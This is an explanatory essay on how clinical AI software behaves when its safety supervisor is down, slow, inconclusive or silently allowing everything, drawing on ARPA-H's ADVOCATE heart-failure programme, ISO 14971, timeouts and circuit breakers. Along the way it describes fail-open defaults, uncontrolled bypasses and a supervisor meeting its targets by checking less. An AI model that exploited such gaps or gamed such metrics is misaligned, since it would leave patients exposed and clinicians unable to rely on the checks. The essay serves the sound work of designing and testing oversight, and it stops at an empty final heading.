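# When an AI safety supervisor does not answer: specifying, testing and justifying fallback in clinical software

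## What a safety supervisor does and how it can fail to answer

A safety supervisor is an automated component that checks the output of another automated system and can let that output proceed, stop it or send it to a person. Clinical software has had simple ones for decades, such as the pharmacy program that compares a new prescription with the patient's allergies. Newer ones check an AI that deals with patients directly. The main reason to add one is to save clinicians' time, since the AI saves little of it if a clinician has to approve every message and dose change. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) says in its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), that it wants a "supervisory agent" in order to move beyond having clinicians review and approve a model's outputs.

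All of this depends on the supervisor answering. It may fail to answer because a server is down, the network drops the request, the check takes longer than the patient can wait, or the case is one the check cannot judge. The software then has an output that neither a clinician nor a machine has cleared. The manufacturer can decide in advance what the software does, if anything, with that output. Otherwise, the result depends on whatever default a programmer chose.

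### From proposal to release

Imagined here is a phone assistant that a hospital gives to its patients with heart failure. It does a small part of what ARPA-H wants its own heart agent to do, which is to help schedule appointments, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. Each day the assistant makes 2,000 proposals across all its patients: 1,800 appointment reminders, 180 changes in the dose of a diuretic (a drug that makes the body pass more water, which keeps fluid off the lungs and legs) and 20 warnings to seek emergency care. The AI that writes these proposals is the primary system.

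A patient's bathroom scale reports a gain of two kilograms in three days, and the primary system proposes doubling her diuretic dose. Before the proposal can reach her, the software passes a copy to the supervisor, along with her weights, medication list and latest kidney results, and starts a timer. The supervisor returns a verdict of "allow", "block" or "inconclusive". A separate release step reads the verdict and sends the new dose to the patient on "allow" but withholds it on "block". Either way, the software records the proposal, the verdict and the time.

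The release step has to be separate from the supervisor, because a supervisor that is down cannot notice that no verdict came or carry out its own fallback. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), which covers small language models that run on local machines, treats admitting a request and releasing an answer as two decisions. It observes that a system with no explicit release decision in effect releases everything it generates. It logs both passes and interventions, because letting an answer through is itself a decision. The system is not clinical, but the same logging is useful in clinical software, because without a record of each "allow", nobody can later tell whether a released dose change was checked.

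### Gates and monitors

A supervisor that works this way is a gate, because the output waits for it. A monitor reads outputs after they have taken effect and raises an alarm if it finds something wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells both arrangements as settings of a single product. In the synchronous mode that AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes, the guardrail scans each piece of an AI's reply before releasing it, which slows the reply. In the asynchronous mode, the user receives the reply at once while the guardrail scans it. Microsoft offers approved customers a similar asynchronous filter and warns them that a user may see harmful text before the filter signals a violation.

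Only a gate needs a fallback for each output, because only a gate holds outputs until the supervisor gives a verdict. When a monitor stops, outputs continue as before, but errors that staff would have heard about within minutes surface later or never. A stopped monitor therefore calls for an alarm, and perhaps a limit on how long the primary system may run unmonitored. The heart-failure assistant could reasonably use a gate for dose changes and a monitor for reminders. A buyer cannot tell from the phrase "real-time oversight" which of the two a product offers, because an asynchronous filter also works in real time.

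### Four ways to go without a good verdict

A supervisor is *unavailable* when it gives no verdict because it is down, unreachable or returning errors. It is *delayed* when the verdict has not arrived by the deadline set for that kind of output. It is *inconclusive* when it answers in time but cannot determine whether the output is safe, perhaps because the patient's last kidney test is eight months old.

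Retrying may get past a dropped connection, and waiting longer may bring in a slow verdict, provided the patient can wait. Neither helps with an inconclusive verdict, which needs a new blood test or a person's judgement. A slow verdict may also arrive after the software has acted without it, and a "block" that arrives a minute after the patient has read her new dose is a reason to ring her.

Some products treat these cases alike. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers the filter that surrounds OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If that filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign of the failure is an error message in one field of the response, which Microsoft advises developers to check. An application that ignores this field will display filtered and unfiltered answers identically. The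 filter looks mainly for hateful, sexual and violent material and for self-harm, so it does not check diuretic doses. Still, a company that builds a health chatbot on the service starts with a default that lets answers through unfiltered when the filter fails.

The fourth way, *silent failure*, is worse because a broken supervisor keeps returning "allow". The release step receives a verdict that looks valid and arrives on time, so no fallback starts. This can happen if an update empties the supervisor's table of rules, so that nothing matches and everything passes. The laboratory feed might also stall, so that the supervisor checks today's dose against last month's potassium result. Or a programmer may have written an error handler that turns every crash into an "allow".

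Zhou and colleagues tested a similar failure by leaving their release check running but deliberately cutting it off from the evidence that earlier steps had gathered. The accuracy of its release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Their system answers questions from documents, and the fault was deliberate, so we can infer little about a clinical product from the size of the drop. But the result shows that a check can keep answering after its decisions have become much less accurate.

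### What the software does instead

The *fallback* is the behaviour that the manufacturer specifies in advance for when there is no usable verdict. To *fail closed* is to withhold the output, and to *fail open* is to release it. Either can be the safer choice depending on the clinical output, just as a fire exit should fail open and a bank vault should fail closed.

A *degraded mode* is a reduced set of functions that the software may still perform without the supervisor. The heart-failure assistant might keep sending reminders, stop proposing doses and show patients the clinic's telephone number. ARPA-H asks for something similar: it wants the supervisor to be able to trigger a hard stop and a move to "safe mode". But this requires a working supervisor that has detected a problem in the primary system. If the supervisor itself does not answer, another component has to make the switch.

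A *bypass* is any route by which an output takes effect without the check. A bypass is controlled if someone has authorised it, limited it and arranged for it to be recorded. Otherwise it is uncontrolled. Failing open can be a controlled bypass, for instance when a manufacturer allows it for one named kind of output and logs each use. The Azure default is an uncontrolled bypass if the developer does not know about it.

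Staff make bypasses too. Hardian Health's *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, a blog post from a consultancy for medical software makers, says that workarounds appear immediately when a system goes offline in the middle of a clinical pathway. This is a consultant's experience, not a study, but it is plausible, and it suggests that failing closed is less cautious than it sounds. A nurse who cannot get a dose change through the software may well phone it through, with no automated check and no log entry.

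### The supervisor as a risk control

*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) gives medical-device makers a method for thinking about this, and it covers software as well as hardware. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For the heart-failure assistant, a wrong dose proposal is a hazard, a patient who receives it is in a hazardous situation, and damage to her kidneys would be the harm. A supervisor is a risk control measure, which the manufacturer adds to reduce the risk to a specified level or keep it there. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

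ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft of guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, restates the order in which manufacturers should consider their options: inherently safe design, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, then information and training for users. A supervisor is a protective measure. ISO's examples of such measures include human oversight with a means to intervene, and measures to limit the effect of losing the connection to a remote server or cloud service. The manufacturer has to verify both that any such measure is in place and that it works.

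Two parts of ISO 14971 bring the supervisor's own failure into the risk analysis. The standard requires the manufacturer to identify hazards in fault conditions as well as in normal ones, and it has a clause on risks that arise from the risk controls themselves. Hardian Health gives the example of an override function, which may prevent one harm but create workflow problems elsewhere. The supervisor ought therefore to appear in the risk file twice, as the measure that catches wrong doses and as a component whose failure could let a wrong dose through or hold back a message that a patient needs.

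Some invented numbers show how much the second entry can matter. Let *c* be the share of harmful proposals that the supervisor catches when it answers, and *u* the share of all proposals for which it gives no usable verdict. If outages strike good and bad proposals alike, the share of harmful proposals that reach patients is

- *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*) when the software fails open;
- (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*) when it fails closed.

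Over 100 days the assistant proposes 18,000 dose changes. Suppose that 180 of them would do harm and that the supervisor catches nine in ten. If it always answers, 18 harmful changes get through. If it gives no usable verdict 5% of the time and the software fails open, about 26 get through, an increase of 45%. If the software fails closed, only about 17 get through, but it also holds back 900 dose changes, of which 891 were sound. A silent failure lowers the catch rate, *c*, but does not change *u*, the share of changes without a usable verdict, so counting missing verdicts will not reveal it.

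The ISO draft helps somewhat with that last problem. It tells manufacturers to include in the overall residual risk the cases where a device could fail "silently". It adds that when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer should estimate the risk from severity alone. For a supervisor over dose changes, this means assuming that silent failure will happen and estimating how severe the harm would be.

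The draft, however, does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so it does not cover many of the supervisors that developers now want to build. ISO 14971 itself has no such exclusion, but it requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying what level is acceptable. A manufacturer can follow the standard and still have to work out whether to fail open or closed.

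### One outage, three kinds of proposal

If the assistant's supervisor goes down for an hour and proposals arrive evenly through the day, the outage affects about 75 reminders, seven or eight dose changes and, more likely than not, one emergency warning.

The reminders hardly matter. Most can wait an hour, and a wrong one sends somebody to the clinic on the wrong day.

Withholding a dose change leaves the patient on the dose her clinician last chose. Releasing a bad one could dehydrate her, drop her blood pressure or injure her kidneys. Clinicians generally adjust diuretics over days, so an hour's wait should do little harm, and failing closed is the safe choice for a matter of hours. A patient who gains fluid all weekend while the proposal waits in a queue is being harmed by the delay, so a withheld dose change has to reach a clinician by a stated time.

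With an emergency warning, by contrast, withholding the message risks more harm than releasing it unchecked. Suppose a patient types that his chest feels tight and that he cannot breathe lying down, and the primary system proposes telling him to call an ambulance. If the software withholds the message, he sees nothing and, because the assistant usually answers, may take its silence to mean that all is well. If the software releases the message unchecked and it is wrong, he has a fright and a needless trip to hospital. People who get several false alarms may stop heeding them, but one false alarm does far less harm than a missed heart attack.

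If a manufacturer made the whole product fail closed, that choice would therefore be tolerable for 1,980 of the day's 2,000 proposals (99%) and bad for the other 20.

Failing open on warnings doesn't help if the primary system never proposes one, because a gate can act only on proposed outputs. If the primary system reads the message about the tight chest and proposes nothing, no output waits for a verdict and no fallback starts. To catch the missing warning, a supervisor would have to read the patient's inputs as well as the agent's outputs and weigh the risk "from action or inaction", as ARPA-H wants its supervisor to do. During an outage that protection is lost too, and the release step cannot detect the missing warning because it has no output to release.

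## The supervisory agent in the US heart-failure programme ADVOCATE

The imagined phone assistant's tasks come from ADVOCATE, a 39-month programme in which ARPA-H is funding real heart agents and a supervisor to oversee them. ARPA-H called for proposals in January 2026 and announced the winners in September. One winner, Atman Health (2026), dated its announcement 9 September. Three companies are building competing heart agents, Stanford University is building the supervisor, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will try out both in health systems. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, calls the supervisor the harder of the two systems to build.

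### What ARPA-H asked for

ARPA-H wants the supervisor to weigh the risk of each output, the urgency of the patient's condition, the accuracy of the proposal and the uncertainty in the agent's reasoning, and then either let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. ARPA-H does not define the "safe mode" that the supervisor should trigger if the agent's reasoning deteriorates, so a team could build anything from a mode in which the agent only sends reminders to one in which it shuts down.

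The supervisor also has to be "disease-agnostic", meaning it should work with other companies' agents for other illnesses, and technically independent of the heart agent. ARPA-H wants separate teams to train the two, because a supervisor trained alongside an agent might agree with it too readily.

The two systems are only partly independent, because in use both will read the same hospital records and the same data from patients' scales and blood-pressure cuffs. A stalled laboratory feed would therefore mislead both the agent and the supervisor, even if the teams had trained them entirely separately. ARPA-H also wants the teams to combine the two systems into a single product.

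ARPA-H wants to move beyond clinician approval of each output, but it asks the health systems to require approval in high-risk scenarios and lets them decide which scenarios those are. *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program* (Apadula), a bidding consultant's summary of a February amendment, reports that ARPA-H made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in scoring proposals. The same amendment narrowed the heart agent's task to heart failure, excluding the care of people who have had heart attacks. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told reporters that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". The scoring rule may add to the risk during outages, because the most cautious fallback for a dose change is to send it to a clinician, and a proposal to do that would have looked less automated.

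It is also unclear whether ARPA-H wants a gate, which decides whether an action may proceed, or a monitor, which watches agents once they are on the market. The call for proposals describes both, but ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the programme's web page, mentions only an "overseer" that monitors agents after deployment. Whether each dose change needs a fallback during an outage depends on whether Stanford builds a gate or a monitor.

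### The targets

ARPA-H set targets for the end of each of the first two years, and may drop a team that misses them.

| What ARPA-H measures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the heart agent is accurate | over 85% | over 95% |
| Recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | over 85% | over 95% |
| Measuring how often the agent makes things up | over 85% | over 95% |
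| Judging how uncertain the agent's inferences are | over 85% | over 95% |
| Judging the patient's urgency and the risk of the intervention | over 90% | over 97% |
| Judging whether the agent hands tasks to the right staff | over 90% | over 97% |
| Response time | under 3 seconds | under 1 second |
| Clinicians' acceptance of the app (0–100) | over 80 | over 90 |
| Quality of summaries for the clinical team (0–100) | over 80 | over 95 |

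A further target is for the protocol connecting the two agents to carry messages in under 100 milliseconds. The heart agent has the same response-time targets as the supervisor. At a gate, the patient waits for one agent and then the other, so if each just met the second-year target, she would wait about two seconds, which is tolerable in a phone call.

### What the targets leave out

The table has no target for availability, the share of time when the supervisor can answer. The programme's final phase lasts 15 months, and the heart agent is meant to work around the clock. A supervisor that was up for 99% of that phase would be down for about 110 hours, and this downtime would not breach any target in the table.

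The table also sets no limit on the slowest answers. ARPA-H does not specify whether the one-second target applies to the average reply, the median or every reply. If it means the average, a supervisor could give 99 replies in half a second each, take 40 seconds over the hundredth, and pass with an average of about 0.9 seconds. At that rate, about two of the imagined assistant's 180 daily dose changes would wait 40 seconds. ARPA-H intends to take the times from audit logs, but a request that never got a reply has no round-trip time. Unless the evaluator counts these requests separately, the average could fail to reflect an outage.

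The third omission is a measure of what the heart agent does when the supervisory agent returns no verdict. The closest target covers record handling, where the heart agent should automatically correct over 90% of data errors by the second year. An agent could meet that target even if it released every unchecked dose during an outage.

The accuracy targets may also fail to expose a silent failure. By the second year, ARPA-H wants fewer than 3% of the heart agent's outputs to contain serious errors. If the agent met that target and the evaluator scored the supervisor by the share of outputs it labels correctly, a broken supervisor that always returned "allow" would be right more than 97% of the time. It would pass its 95% target without catching one serious error. ARPA-H does not define the score, so the evaluator can avoid this by planting many errors in the test cases or by separately reporting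 the share of errors that the supervisor catches.

ARPA-H amended the call twice in February 2026, but neither amendment appears to have dealt with these omissions. BidPulsar's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)*, a repost of the official notice, lists the revised sections, which include neither the metrics nor the description of the supervisor. The second amendment did revise the account of the final trials, but Apadula's summary of its main changes does not mention supervisor outages. In its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, ARPA-H says that safety is critical but requires no particular method. It invites bidders to propose their own safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The FAQs do not discuss the supervisor's availability or failure.

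The omission therefore seems to occur throughout the programme's published requirements, though the signed contracts may be stricter. ARPA-H lets bidders propose their own milestones and refines the timetable in negotiation, so Stanford may have promised an unpublished availability figure.

For now, the health systems seem to be responsible for specifying the fallback. By the end of the first year, they have to produce an assessment of the agents' impact that includes ways to reduce the risks and the teams accountable for doing so. A careful hospital would include its fallback in that assessment. But if each health system writes its own, then during an outage the same heart-failure agent could withhold dose changes at Kaiser and release them at Duke.

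### If Stanford's slowest stage is late

Stanford's supervisor will have three stages, each using more computing than the one before. The first filters out unusual outputs, the second applies rules, and the third is what ARPA-H calls a "deep-research auditing agent". For each claim it judges, the supervisor will give a reason that people can inspect. For the patient whose diuretic dose the agent proposes doubling, the first stage might compare the new dose with the usual range, and the second might check it against her kidney results. The third might search her records and the treatment guidelines for another explanation of her weight gain.

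ARPA-H does not give timings for the three stages or specify whether every output passes through all of them. A design that escalates presumably reserves the third stage for cases that the first two cannot settle. That stage is likely to be by far the slowest, because its agent looks things up and writes out its reasons, which takes much more processing than applying a table of rules.

This could conflict with the one-second target. In an invented example, the first two stages take 0.2 seconds together, and a case that reaches the third takes 30 seconds in all. The average then stays under one second only if fewer than 2.7% of outputs reach the third stage. A team struggling to meet the target could do so by escalating less often, and so checking less.

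Late verdicts would also tend to fall on the most worrying proposals. In the earlier calculation, the missing 5% of verdicts were spread evenly across good and bad proposals, and failing open let through about 26 of the 180 harmful dose changes. Now suppose that the missing 5% are cases stuck in the third stage, and that they include half of the harmful changes. Failing open would then let through 99 harmful changes: those 90, plus nine that the supervisor misses among the rest. The same rate of missing verdicts lets through nearly four times as many harmful changes, because the first two stages have picked out the dangerous cases for the third.

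Stanford has several options when the third stage misses its deadline. It could let the result of the first two stages stand, but that would fail open on the cases those stages could not settle. It could return "inconclusive" and send the case to a clinician. Or it could let the action go ahead, finish the audit afterwards and alert someone if the audit finds a problem, which would turn the third stage into a monitor.

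A simpler answer for dose changes is to wait. One second is a sensible limit for a conversational reply, but a change to a diuretic dose could wait ten minutes for the third stage's verdict and go to a clinician if none arrived. An emergency warning cannot wait that long, and a single response-time target for all outputs does not reflect this difference.

ARPA-H had expected to fund more than one team in each part of the programme and to drop the weaker ones, but it chose only Stanford for the supervisor. All three heart agents will therefore depend on one supervisor design, and a fault in it could leave them all without a verdict at once. If Stanford falls behind, ARPA-H has no second supervisor team to turn to.

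### Rules inside the heart agents

Two of the heart agents will contain their own safety checks. Updoc is separating its conversational AI from clinical decisions with a rules system, written by clinicians, that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, found in FDA records that the agency had cleared an Updoc product for a narrower task in December 2025, managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, describes the heart agent as building on that work.

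Atman Health goes further by leaving clinical decisions to a separate engine. Its language model reads records and talks to patients, while the engine applies more than 9,000 explicit criteria and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks for reasons the patient should not take it. It also records the logic behind each recommendation and a hazard classification under ISO 14971. The third company, Tempus AI, is extending its existing health app, and ARPA-H does not mention Tempus using a comparable rules engine.

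These rules could make a degraded mode possible. If Stanford's supervisor went down, Updoc's agent might still carry out a small set of dose changes that its rules fully cover, such as returning a patient to a dose she took safely last month, and hold back the rest. That would be better than having to allow all dose changes or none.

But the rules cannot simply replace the supervisor. The company that built the agent also built the rules, so they lack the independence that ARPA-H wants. They also depend on the data they receive, so a dose can satisfy every protocol and still be wrong if the scale sent another person's weight. A manufacturer that relied on the rules during an outage would have to show how much protection they give with the supervisor switched off.

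### The independent evaluator

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) to test the agents. The call for proposals sets out two studies, which start nine and 21 months into the programme and must each be finished in two months. The first uses synthetic data and simulated patients. In the second, real people use the heart agents while JHU/APL compares the agents' performance with cardiologists'. The results help ARPA-H decide which teams continue, and the companies can use the data in their applications to the FDA.

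The duties of the evaluator, JHU/APL, include probing the agents' limits with "edge-case scenarios", and an unreachable supervisor would be an obvious one. JHU/APL could cut the connection halfway through a simulated conversation, or slow it until the supervisor's verdicts arrived after the deadline, and record what the simulated patient received. Because it also helps to develop the programme's metrics, it could set a pass mark for this test. ARPA-H has not announced any such test.

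Kaiser Permanente's plan to run the agents first in shadow mode offers another chance to collect evidence. In shadow mode, software works on real patients' data but its outputs do not affect their care. A few months in this mode would show how often the supervisor is late on a busy Monday morning, at no risk to anyone. According to Pennic, Updoc's agent will go into clinical trials under an Investigational Device Exemption, FDA's permission to study an unauthorised device in people. Patients in those trials will depend on the fallback before FDA has decided whether to authorise the product, so the evidence would be needed before the trials begin.

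### Can a development tool control care?

Under ARPA-H's plan, the heart agent must obtain FDA authorisation as a medical device, while its supervisor is to obtain FDA qualification as a Medical Device Development Tool. ARPA-H ruled out any supervisor not designed for that qualification.

A development tool is a method, material or measurement that helps manufacturers assess a device's safety, effectiveness or performance, such as a questionnaire that scores heart-failure symptoms in a trial. FDA qualifies a tool for a stated "context of use", within which manufacturers can rely on the tool's results without justifying the tool again in every application. ARPA-H hopes qualification will make the supervisor the industry's standard tool for monitoring AI agents.

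This suits part of the supervisor's work. If Stanford's system reads 10,000 of a heart agent's past recommendations and counts the unsafe ones, it measures a device's performance, much as the questionnaire does. Continuous monitoring once the agent is on sale also fits, though less neatly.

It is much less suited to a supervisor that acts as a gate. ARPA-H wants a protocol that gives the supervisor "direct live control" of the heart agent and lets it change the agent's settings. Blocking a dose change alters a patient's treatment, and a wrong block may harm the patient. Evidence that a tool is reliable for assessing safety does not prove that a safety control will work in use.

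FDA could conceivably define a context of use that includes live control. ARPA-H has involved the agency from the start because it wants new rules for this kind of product, and these might include a new reading of the tool programme. In ARPA-H's award announcement, Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, spoke of "continuous ongoing monitoring of autonomous clinical AI" but did not mention control. ARPA-H has not reported an FDA view on whether qualification would cover a gate.

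Another obstacle is that ARPA-H wants the supervisor to work for any disease and any agent, but will tune and validate it on patients with heart disease. Evidence that it judges diuretic doses well would not justify using it to supervise an agent that adjusts epilepsy drugs.

Even a generous qualification would not cover the fallback, because qualification concerns how well a tool measures when it is working. If the tool gives no verdict on a dose change, the outcome depends on the release step, which in most designs would belong to the heart agent or to the hospital's software. A company that relies on the supervisor to make its heart agent safe should therefore describe the supervisor's failures, and its own response to them, in the heart agent's application. Atman Health (2026) said in November that it aims to apply within the programme's first 24 months through De Novo, FDA's route for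 new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device. That application would be the place to set out what Atman's agent does when Stanford's supervisor does not answer.

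## A patient-portal assistant whose supervisor is late or unreachable

ARPA-H left the fallback to its teams. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) includes one in its design for supervising AI agents of any kind. One of its examples is a hospital assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. The assistant proposes a next step with each draft: only send the reply, have a nurse or clinician review the case, or escalate it urgently.

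The design has the same parts as the heart-failure assistant under different names. The "Proposer" is the primary system, the "Safety Oracle" is the supervisor and the "Enforcement layer" is the release step. This supervisor returns a safety score and an estimate of its own uncertainty rather than "allow" or "block", and the release step applies the hospital's risk policy to both to make the decision. Because the policy is outside the supervisor, the release step can still apply it when the supervisor is down.

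### A fallback for each level of risk

If the supervisor does not answer within its latency budget, the fallback depends on the risk of the proposed action. The release step blocks a high-risk action and sends it for priority audit. It may let a lower-risk action proceed, provided it logs the action and escalates it for review. If the supervisor keeps failing, a circuit breaker moves the whole deployment into a degraded mode.

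Malomgré and Simoens count irreversible operations, privileged use of software tools and "high-impact actuation" as high-risk. A message to a patient doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. In their example, a patient feels dizzy after starting a new drug, and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply with no clinical review. The release step withholds the draft if the supervisor is too uncertain about it, but they don't work through a timeout. A hospital that classed replies as lower-risk because they are only text would release this one unchecked if the supervisor timed out. A reply's risk class should depend on what it tells the patient to do or not to worry about.

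Blocking also causes problems, because the supervisor gives a single verdict on the reply and the next step. Suppose a patient reports chest pain, the assistant proposes urgent escalation, and the verdict is late. Taken literally, the policy blocks both the reply and the escalation, so no clinician hears about the chest pain. A safer release step would hold the reply but still alert a nurse.

The audit queue will not necessarily help that patient either. It is meant to find and correct the supervisor's faults, software agents can do much of the work, and Malomgré and Simoens set no deadline for answering the patient. A hospital would need a second route to a staffed inbox, with a time limit, and a holding message telling the patient to expect a person.

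### What the prototype tested

Malomgré and Simoens tested the portal design on 15 invented cases, of which six were safe, six unsafe and three borderline. The Proposer passed on drafts supplied with the cases, so no AI wrote the replies. The supervisor was a formula that scored medication terms, signs of urgency, the quality of the evidence and whether the proposed level of review was high enough.

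At first the system allowed the six safe cases and escalated the other nine. Automated auditors generated more cases, looked for violations of four written rules and patched the supervisor. Escalations fell to six after the first round of patches and to none after the second. The system then allowed nine cases and blocked six, as intended.

The result shows that small patches can change a supervisor's decisions without retraining the primary system. But the patches are crude. One blocks any draft containing the phrase "stop taking", so as described it would also block "do not stop taking your warfarin". Malomgré and Simoens do not claim clinical validity or production safety. They also report no test with a slow or unreachable supervisor, so their timeout rules, circuit breaker and degraded mode are untried proposals. They do not specify the latency budget or the number of failures that should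 trip the breaker.

### Choosing a timeout

A timeout is the longest that software will wait for a reply to one request. Nextpoint's *Article Review*, a set of notes on the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, describes how Amazon chooses one. Engineers choose an acceptable share of requests to cut off needlessly, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the time within which the other 99.9% finish.

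As with ARPA-H's one-second target, an average doesn't show how often the supervisor will be late. Suppose it answers 1,990 of the heart-failure assistant's 2,000 daily checks in 0.4 seconds and takes 30 seconds for each of the other ten. The average is 0.55 seconds, but with a ten-second timeout, ten proposals a day (0.5%) reach the fallback. Even the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finish, is only 0.4 seconds. If the slow checks fall evenly across the proposals, a dose change reaches the fallback nearly every day and an emergency warning about every ten days. The manufacturer therefore has to design the fallback as an ordinary part of care.

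Real systems have such tails. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for 4,155 turns of conversation with Airbnb's customer-support assistant. Half finished within 4.8 seconds and 90% within 6.5, but the slowest 1% took 10.4 seconds or more. The assistant easily met Airbnb's launch rule, which required 90% of turns to finish within ten seconds, even though more than 1% took longer than that. The stage most like a supervisor, which checks the reply and prepares it for display, had a median of 0.7 seconds and a 99th percentile of 2.3, so a two-second timeout would have cut off at least 1% of turns. These timings come from one company's servers over four days, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

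### Retries

Retries add work for a supervisor that may already be slow. For example, a supervisor that serves many hospitals might be able to handle 100 checks a second and normally receive 80. If it slows down, the checks time out, and every hospital's software retries each check three times, it could receive up to 320 requests a second. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) calls this a retry storm and warns that it may continue until the system fails completely.

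The usual remedy is exponential backoff, where the software waits longer before each attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Programmers add jitter, a random variation in the waits, so that clients that failed at the same time do not all retry at once. AWS also advises capping the number of retries or the total time they take.

The cap on time matters most for patients. With a ten-second timeout and three retries after waits of one, two and four seconds, the software takes 47 seconds to stop retrying. That delay is harmless for a reminder but much too long for a patient reporting chest tightness. The manufacturer therefore needs a timeout for each request and a separate deadline for each kind of output. At that deadline, the software stops retrying and starts the fallback.

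AWS recommends retries for idempotent operations, which have no further effect when repeated. Asking a supervisor twice for a verdict is normally harmless, but telling a patient twice to "add 40 mg" could double the increase. A message that states the total dose, such as "take 80 mg a day", gives her the right dose however many times she reads it.

### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker stops software from calling a service that keeps failing. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker starts *closed*, passing requests through and counting recent failures. If too many failures occur within a set period, it *opens* and rejects requests immediately until a timer expires. It then becomes *half-open* and lets a trial request through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds and opens again if it fails.

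When the circuit breaker is open, the software stops sending requests to the supervisor. Whether it then releases outputs (fails open) or withholds them (fails closed) is a separate decision.

Circuit-breaker settings made for busy websites can be useless in a clinic. archman.dev's programming tutorial *Circuit Breaker* describes an example breaker that opens after five failures in ten seconds. The heart-failure assistant makes one proposal every 43 seconds on average. If the proposals arrived evenly, that breaker would stay closed through a week-long outage.

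Suppose instead that the breaker opens after three timeouts within five minutes and stays open for three minutes, and that each request is allowed ten seconds and no retries. An outage might then run as follows.

| Time | What happens | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The supervisor crashes | Closed |
| 9:00:20 | The first proposal times out | Closed |
| 9:01:03 | The second times out | Closed |
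| 9:01:46 | The third times out | Opens |
| 9:01:46 to 9:04:46 | Four proposals go straight to the fallback | Open |
| 9:05:11 | The next proposal serves as the trial request and times out ten seconds later | Half-open, then open |
| 9:05:21 to 9:08:21 | Four more go straight to the fallback; the supervisor restarts at 9:07:00 | Open |
| 9:08:46 | A second trial request gets its verdict in 0.4 seconds | Half-open, then closed |

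Twelve proposals reach the fallback, two of them after the supervisor has restarted. In return, six patients avoid a ten-second wait, which hardly matters. At this volume the breaker is useful mainly as a trigger, because its opening gives a definite time to start the degraded mode and page an engineer. If 0.5% of verdicts were late at random, these settings would open the breaker by chance only once or twice a year.

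AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* uses the example of a shop whose order service calls a payment service, where payments stop when the breaker opens. If a supervisor's breaker opens, the primary system keeps producing outputs without checks, so the release step has to apply the right fallback to each one. AWS also recommends that administrators be able to force a breaker open or closed. In clinical software, forcing it open switches off the supervisor and lets any output that fails open bypass the checks. That bypass needs an authorised person, a time limit and a log entry.

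The table used a real patient's proposal as the trial request, which the software should avoid. It could instead send an invented proposal with a plainly dangerous dose and close the breaker only if the supervisor blocks it. If any timely reply counted as success, the breaker would close even when the supervisor had restarted with no rules loaded and was allowing everything.

### When the verdict arrives after the fallback

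Suppose a proposal to double a patient's diuretic dose has no verdict by its ten-minute deadline, so the software passes it to a nurse. The nurse reads the record, phones the patient and tells her to stay on her current dose. Two minutes later, the supervisor's "allow" arrives. If the release step acts on every "allow", the patient receives a message telling her to double the dose. Retries add to the danger because two copies of one request can produce two verdicts, and a supervisor built on a language model may allow one and block the other.

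Malomgré and Simoens give every record in their audit system a unique identifier so that a retry does not duplicate its effects. They set no rule for late verdicts, but one could be built the same way, by giving each proposal an identifier. Once the fallback has acted, the release step marks that proposal as settled, and no later "allow" can release it. A late "block" on a proposal already released goes to staff at once. Withheld proposals also need an expiry time, or a dose calculated from a patient's weight on Friday could go out on Monday when the supervisor recovers.

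The software should still store the late verdicts. They give the manufacturer a first estimate of how often the fallback releases a reminder that the supervisor would have blocked, for example three of the last 200.

### Slow servers and missing rules

When the planning model in Airbnb's assistant runs too many steps, makes an invalid request or receives inconsistent information, the assistant falls back to writing a cautious reply from the information it already has. In this fallback, it cannot invent an action or skip the rules that send safety matters to a person. Zhao and colleagues log what triggered each fallback. They separate infrastructure failures, such as timeouts and malformed data, from policy failures, such as an ambiguous case or one with no permitted action, because different people have to fix the two kinds.

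In a hospital, too, engineers can repair a slow server, but a clinician has to decide what the supervisor should do about a drug missing from its rules. If a log recorded both failures as "no verdict", a hospital with nine timeouts and one missing-drug failure a day could fix its server, see failures drop by 90% and still leave patients on that drug without a check. The Alignment Flywheel sends both timeouts and uncertain cases to its audit system, where verifiers compare cases with written norms, but this comparison will not show why a server was slow.

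Zhao and colleagues do not report how often each kind of failure occurred or whether separate logs sped up repairs. Still, recording the cause adds only one field to the log.

### A model that returned nothing

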